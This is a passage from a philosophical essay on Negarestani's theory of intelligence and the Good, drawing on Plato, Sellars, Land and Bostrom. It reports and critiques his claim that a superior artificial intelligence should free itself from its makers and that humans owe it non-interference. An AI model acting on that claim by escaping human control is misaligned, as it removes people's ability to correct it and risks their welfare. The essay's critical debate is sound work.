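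Petersen's proposal would help Negarestani, because coherence gives an agent a way to criticise a goal without appealing to a higher one, which the paperclip machine lacked. But a coherent set of goals can still be terrible. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Extending the proposal to the machine's designers is also doubtful. Parents who did not take their religion from their own parents may still want their children to keep it, and a machine could likewise want its successors to share its goals without itself adopting those of its makers.

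Developers can change what a language model tends to pursue by training it further, but that alone does not support Negarestani's claim, because training can make the change without the model examining an aim and rejecting it. A closer test would be to give a model good and bad reasons against one of its aims, with no reward for changing, and check whether only the good reasons altered what it did.

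### Land and growth without norms

Nick Land also rejects the idea of a superintelligence that serves a fixed human purpose, but he gives norms no role. According to Moynihan, Land argues that electronic computers abolish the difference between representing something and doing something, since a program is itself data. Land thinks this makes the distinction between "is" and "ought" nonsensical. In his view, the only thing a self-improving AI needs at the start is a will to think.

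*Intelligence and Spirit* never mentions Land by name, but Le reads it as an extended reply to him and finds ten objections in it. The objection about goals is that a self-organising process is not truly intelligent unless it can determine its own norms. Moynihan adds that without norms, judgements can become more numerous but not better or worse. Le believes that Land can answer all ten objections, some of which attack positions Land does not hold. Land, like Bostrom, can certainly refuse the objection about goals by rejecting Negarestani's definition of intelligence. Land may then be right that machines will outgrow us, but he has no grounds for calling the result an improvement. His will to think also looks like a fixed goal, with thought in place of paperclips, and Moynihan accordingly treats Land's machine and Bostrom's as two versions of the same maximizer.

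Negarestani faces a similar problem, because he says in the e-flux essay that the ultimate ends of a self-determining intelligence are to maintain and develop its own autonomy. If it can revise those ends, it could reason its way into giving up its autonomy, and perhaps into making paperclips forever. If it cannot revise them, it has a fixed goal. His best answer would be to treat autonomy as he treats health, as an end that an agent keeps while revising its view of what that end requires. The claim on page 397 would then hold for every goal except autonomy.

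## What the Good adds

An intelligence that can revise its ends needs a standard for telling an improvement from a mistake. Autonomy does not provide one, because an agent can freely choose to become worse. Negarestani finds this standard in Plato's idea of the Good, which he approaches through two essays by Sellars.

### The Good in the *Republic* and the *Philebus*

In Book VI of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that no other knowledge or possession is of any use to us unless we know the Good. He does not define the Good, but he rejects two definitions. Most people identify it with pleasure, yet they have to admit that some pleasures are bad. Cleverer people identify it with knowledge, but when asked what knowledge they mean, they can only say knowledge of the good. Socrates instead compares the Good to the sun. The sun lets our eyes see things and makes things grow, and the Good lets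 our minds know things and gives those things their being. He also says that every soul pursues the Good, and that nobody is content with things that only seem good, even though many people are content to seem just.

The *Philebus* takes up a more practical question, whether pleasure or intelligence makes a human life good. Socrates asks his companion Protarchus to imagine a life full of pleasure but without memory or judgement. In such a life, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself, and would live like a mollusc. A life of perfect understanding without any pleasure doesn't attract him either, so they conclude that a good life must combine the two. They include every kind of knowledge but leave out the violent pleasures that disturb thinking. Socrates says that they cannot capture the Good in a single form, but that beauty, proportion and truth together make the mixture good.

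Plato's only known public lecture was also on the Good. Gilbert (2012), in *Plato's Lost Lecture "On the Good"*, finds just one reliable quotation from it, four Greek words meaning roughly that the Good is one. He reads the *Philebus* as Plato's attempt to explain how the Good can be one when there are many different goods. Negarestani has a similar problem, because he wants a single ideal that can order knowledge, welfare and freedom. Plato's answer rests on a metaphysics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics* calls hazy. Sellars gives Negarestani a way to use the Good without first settling that metaphysics, which is to treat the Good as the aim of a craft.

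### Living as a craft

The two essays are "The Soul as Craftsman" (1967) and "Reason and the Art of Living in Plato" (1974). Negarestani summarises their argument in the second part of the e-flux essay. A craft has recipes, and each step has the form "to make an O, in circumstances C one ought to do A". To make bread in a cold kitchen, for example, one ought to let the dough rise for longer. A recipe also lists the ingredients, with their amounts and order. These ingredients may come from other crafts, as flour comes from the miller. The steps of a recipe are true or false, so a baker can be wrong about how long the dough needs, and other bakers can give her reasons to change her mind.

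This makes it possible to separate the principles of a craft from its conventions. Negarestani's example is a builders' guild that issues rules for houses. A rule that beams must be strong enough to carry the roof matches a principle, since anyone who wants the house to stand ought to use such beams. But a corrupt guild might require materials that only its members can get. That rule is only a convention, an order to "do that!" Anyone who understands building can see that houses do not need those materials. Negarestani concludes that the principles of a craft give people grounds to challenge custom and law, including the laws of a city.

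In the craft of living, the mind is both the craftsman and the material. Someone who notices that envy distorts her opinion of a colleague's work, and learns to read the work before looking at the name, is using her mind to improve itself. Many steps in this craft are only means to something else, but Negarestani lists knowledge and understanding, general welfare, and freedom as good in themselves. Tankha (1990) finds a related idea in Plato's early dialogues, where philosophy is the craft of virtue and produces self-knowledge. But in Tankha's account the craft aims at the good of individuals, while Negarestani wants it to produce something beyond them.

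In the comparison with building, we can call the guild corrupt because we already know what a house is for. In Book X of the *Republic*, Plato says that the flute player knows which flutes are good, and that the maker has to trust the player's judgment. A mind that makes itself, however, has no separate user to consult. The goods in themselves are meant to define what its work is for, but Negarestani lists them without showing that they are the right ones.

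### The good life and the political question

Negarestani says the intelligence he has in mind tries to make a good or satisfying life, not just to prolong its existence in clever ways. For this it needs self-knowledge, both of what it is now and of what it could become. It also needs practical truths about what would be good for such a being, based on how things really are rather than on respectable opinion. Finally, it has to bring its activities together in a unified striving, so that they support one another.

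He then equates making a good life with making intelligence. His reason seems to be that an intelligence cannot find out what would satisfy it without finding out what it is, and that the search will change it. A woman who takes up the violin to relax may discover that she cares about playing well. She now practises scales she would once have found dull, and different things make an evening satisfying for her. For Negarestani, philosophy's task is to work out how satisfaction and change depend on each other, so that an agent can decide what to do first without relying on a vague sense of what matters most.

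Negarestani applies the idea to politics by adapting a question often attributed to Socrates, "What exactly are you trying to do?" He would ask every political project what good life it is trying to bring about, for what kind of subject, and how. For example, a party that promises a four-day working week can usually explain how it would pay for the extra day off, but Negarestani would also want to know what the day is for. The party might think of voters as tired workers who need rest, or as people who could learn to run their own workplaces, and the two views lead to different laws. A party that cannot answer these questions is offering only means, or promising results it cannot explain how to achieve.

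Many liberals would object that the state should let citizens choose their own idea of a good life. Negarestani replies that the idea does not go away when politics gives it up. Markets sell people lifestyles in its place, and fundamentalists claim the right to define it. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that a government should adopt an official answer, since even a revisable one can do harm while it is in force. His distinction between principle and convention helps more, because it gives citizens a way to object that a law serves the lawmakers instead of the life it was supposed to make possible.

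### Making something better than oneself

Negarestani's boldest claim is that an intelligence cannot pursue the Good adequately unless it tries to bring about something better than itself. A teacher who cares more about mathematics than about her own standing will hope that some of her pupils outdo her. Likewise, an intelligence that cares about intelligence, and not only its own, has no reason to limit its aims to what it can itself become.

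He turns the claim into a "philosophical test" for general intelligence, which he contrasts with tests of problem-solving and with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He first says that an intelligence must be able to bring about another that surpasses it in every respect, but in the next sentence he requires only that it conceive of doing so and strive to make it real. Nobody could know that human beings pass the stricter version until they had brought about such an intelligence. A contented sage would fail the looser version, but a few people with a serious plan might already pass it.

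Negarestani attaches a duty to the test. He says that an intelligence that wills the good must free itself from whatever gave rise to it, and that a species able to recognise the good must help such a successor instead of standing in its way. He bases this on what he calls the most basic principle of emancipation, "liberate that which liberates itself from you". The successor would acknowledge us as part of its history but would not let us hold it back. He adds that we should not think of it as benevolent or malevolent.

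### What "better" means

All of this depends on what "better" means. If it meant "more capable", a machine that builds a faster paperclip machine would pass the philosophical test. If it meant "closer to whatever the intelligence has come to value", any change of values would look like an improvement afterwards, whether the agent had reasoned its way into cruelty or out of it.

Moynihan derives "better" from objectivity, arguing that being objective means submitting one's claims to judgement, that judging means measuring against the good, and that anyone with an idea of the good has an idea of the better. This shows that a thinker needs some distinction between better and worse, but not how to draw it. Negarestani's definitions do not help because they are circular. He describes the good life as the making of intelligence, and the highest intelligence as the one that recognises and realises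 the good. Socrates criticised the same circularity in people who identify the good with knowledge of the good.

Negarestani's own work offers two ways out of the circle. One is to take the list of goods in themselves seriously. If general welfare is good in itself, a successor that ruins everyone else's welfare is worse in that respect, even if it judges itself better. The other is to define improvement by how an agent reaches it. *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude* quotes a 2025 text in which Negarestani describes rationality as a set of practices that force revision to meet resistance, such as counter-arguments and attempts at replication. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he also attacks positions that make themselves immune to reasons. On this view, a change is an improvement only if it can survive others' objections, so an agent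 that silences its critics can't justifiably claim to be better.

Both ways out make it hard to maintain that the successor is neither benevolent nor malevolent. An intelligence that surpasses us in every respect would also treat others better than we do, unless "every respect" excludes the treatment of others. Negarestani could answer that he is only separating the Good from kindness towards human beings. Triple Ampersand's *Learners of the World, Unite! Part III* (2025), an essay influenced by him, similarly says that the Form of the Good is "not the Form of the Nice". That is reasonable, since a good judge may disappoint everyone in the courtroom. But a good judge still has to hear them, and Negarestani does not say that the successor would have to hear us.

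### Why anyone should accept the duty

The guild suggests an argument for the duty. Suppose people could help create a better kind of mind but block it only because they want to remain the most intelligent beings on Earth. They would be like builders who insist on their own materials to protect their privilege, while claiming to defend a principle. If they value knowledge and freedom for their own sake, they have no good reason to object when someone else has more of both.

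The argument answers people who object because they fear for their rank, but people may also object because they fear for their lives. Negarestani compares future intelligence to grown children. In a conversation with Mackay about what it means to be on the side of intelligence, he says that we remember and honour our parents but do not let them impede what we can become. The comparison supports less than he needs. Parents should not lock a grown daughter in the house, but they may lock their own door if she threatens them, and most people think that she owes them something for her upbringing. Parents also have duties to a child because the child exists. The comparison does not show whether anyone can have a duty to a mind that nobody has made yet, and that will have no complaint if nobody ever makes it.

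Moynihan argues, as a consolation, that any later general intelligence would have to remember us as its past, because no mind can do without the history that produced it. But it could remember us without caring about us. Historians remember the peoples that empires destroyed, often in great detail, but this doesn't help those who died.

Nothing in the argument requires thought to abolish the beings who now do the thinking, because a successor can surpass them without replacing them, as a pupil can surpass a teacher who goes on teaching. Surpassing is harder to separate from replacing when resources are short. If the successor wanted the farmland that feeds a city, "not being impeded" could mean that the city starves. Negarestani's rule that intelligent action should not damage the social and natural structures that support other activities would count against taking the land. The duty is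 much easier to accept if it covers only successors that keep this rule, but he does not state that condition.

### From nowhere and nowhen to the next step

In the book, Negarestani describes the project of intelligence as one from "nowhere and nowhen" (page 21, quoted by Moynihan). The philosopher Thomas Nagel popularized the phrase "the view from nowhere" for an outlook that does not depend on the viewer's own position. Negarestani extends this idea to time and calls it a "necessary task" for reason. It bears on the Good because a claim about what is better cannot rest only on the fact that I make it, or that people make it now. If the corrupt guild's rule is bad, it was bad before anyone noticed and would be bad in any other city with the same needs.

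Moynihan explains the idea with a passage from Fichte, a German philosopher who came between Kant and Hegel. Fichte declares that he is eternal because he has taken on a task that no amount of time could complete. Moynihan takes this to mean that the task's authority does not depend on any date, place or species, not that Fichte or his work will last forever. He explains Negarestani's refusal to be humble before death in the same way. When a mathematician dies, her theorem is still true, and other people can continue her work.

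Unlike a theorem, which doesn't depend on any particular mathematician, a craft needs craftsmen, whose work takes time. The recipe for living also depends on circumstances, the C in "in circumstances C one ought to do A", which a view from nowhere and nowhen leaves unspecified. A doctor can learn from the ideal that health is always worth pursuing, but not whether to spend this year's money on vaccines or on a new ward. Negarestani accepts that action has to respond to context, and he wants formal methods for planning it, including a logic for robots that tracks how each action changes the world. With such methods, one could work out what follows from a choice, but somebody would still have to make it, with limited time and for people who will die.

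When Mackay asks what any of us can contribute, Negarestani says he wants to work on education, from child-rearing to developmental psychology. He complains that markets drive education everywhere, that the left tends to neglect scientific facts, and that the right tends to pile up facts as if values would follow from them. The education he has in mind would prepare a good life for an intelligence that has not yet worked out what it is. One could support every part of this practical programme without believing in a duty to a successor.

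### Wanting and aiming at the Good

Mackay also asks whether a thirst for the Good is "enough of a driver" to bring about intelligence. He points out that human intelligence grew out of blind strivings, and some writers on AI think a real artificial mind would need sexuality or some other irrational drive. Negarestani calls this a pseudo-problem. He thinks people who demand emotion from a machine do not know what emotion is and are projecting their own ignorance. He answered the point about blind strivings with his remark that natural processes condition a mind without steering it.

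This helps explain what makes a judgement correct, but it leaves open what makes anyone act on that judgement. Plato's answer was that every soul already wants what is really good and goes wrong only about what that is. Sellars keeps something of this when he describes the Forms as objects of striving. Negarestani cannot assume that an artificial agent would want the Good, since that would beg the question against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

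Elsewhere in the conversation, Negarestani more usefully suggests, following the Stoics, that emotions contain beliefs, so reasoning can correct them, and that we could even devise new emotions. The Good would then work through an agent's existing motives and gradually reshape them. A student who begins medicine to please her parents may come to care about her patients because she learns things about them that make her old motive seem inadequate. This is believable for people, who start with many motives. Someone would have to supply a machine's first motives, and Mackay's question would then be which of those motives can grow in this way.

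Even an agent who wants the Good has to aim at it without knowing what it is. Plato raises this problem in the *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can search for a thing he does not know, or recognise it when he finds it. Triple Ampersand's essay answers with prolepsis, which means treating something as already present in order to help it come about. Adults say "hello" to infants as if they could answer, and in time the infants do. A child doesn't need to understand conversation to move towards it, because other people already treat her as someone who can converse. The essay concludes that intelligence "is always proleptic", and connects this with Book VII of the *Republic*, where Socrates says that education turns the whole soul around until it can look at the Good, rather than putting sight into blind eyes.

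Prolepsis explains how a beginner can aim at something she does not yet grasp, but it relies on adults who do grasp it. An infant, like Kanzi, has companions who can already talk, but humanity as a whole has nobody to treat it as the better intelligence it might become. It also matters who treats the learner this way, since a cult can treat a recruit as the believer he will become. The essay tries to exclude such cases by contrasting pedagogy, in which learners examine the reasons for what they learn, with education that only makes them conform.

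People can make comparisons without a more advanced mind to guide them. A cook can taste that the soup has too much salt without any idea of a perfect soup, and a citizen can see that the guild's rule is corrupt without a plan for the ideal city. Corrections like these give "better" a meaning before anyone knows what would be best. They are a much less certain guide to a mind that surpasses us in every respect, because we would have to judge it with the abilities it is supposed to surpass.
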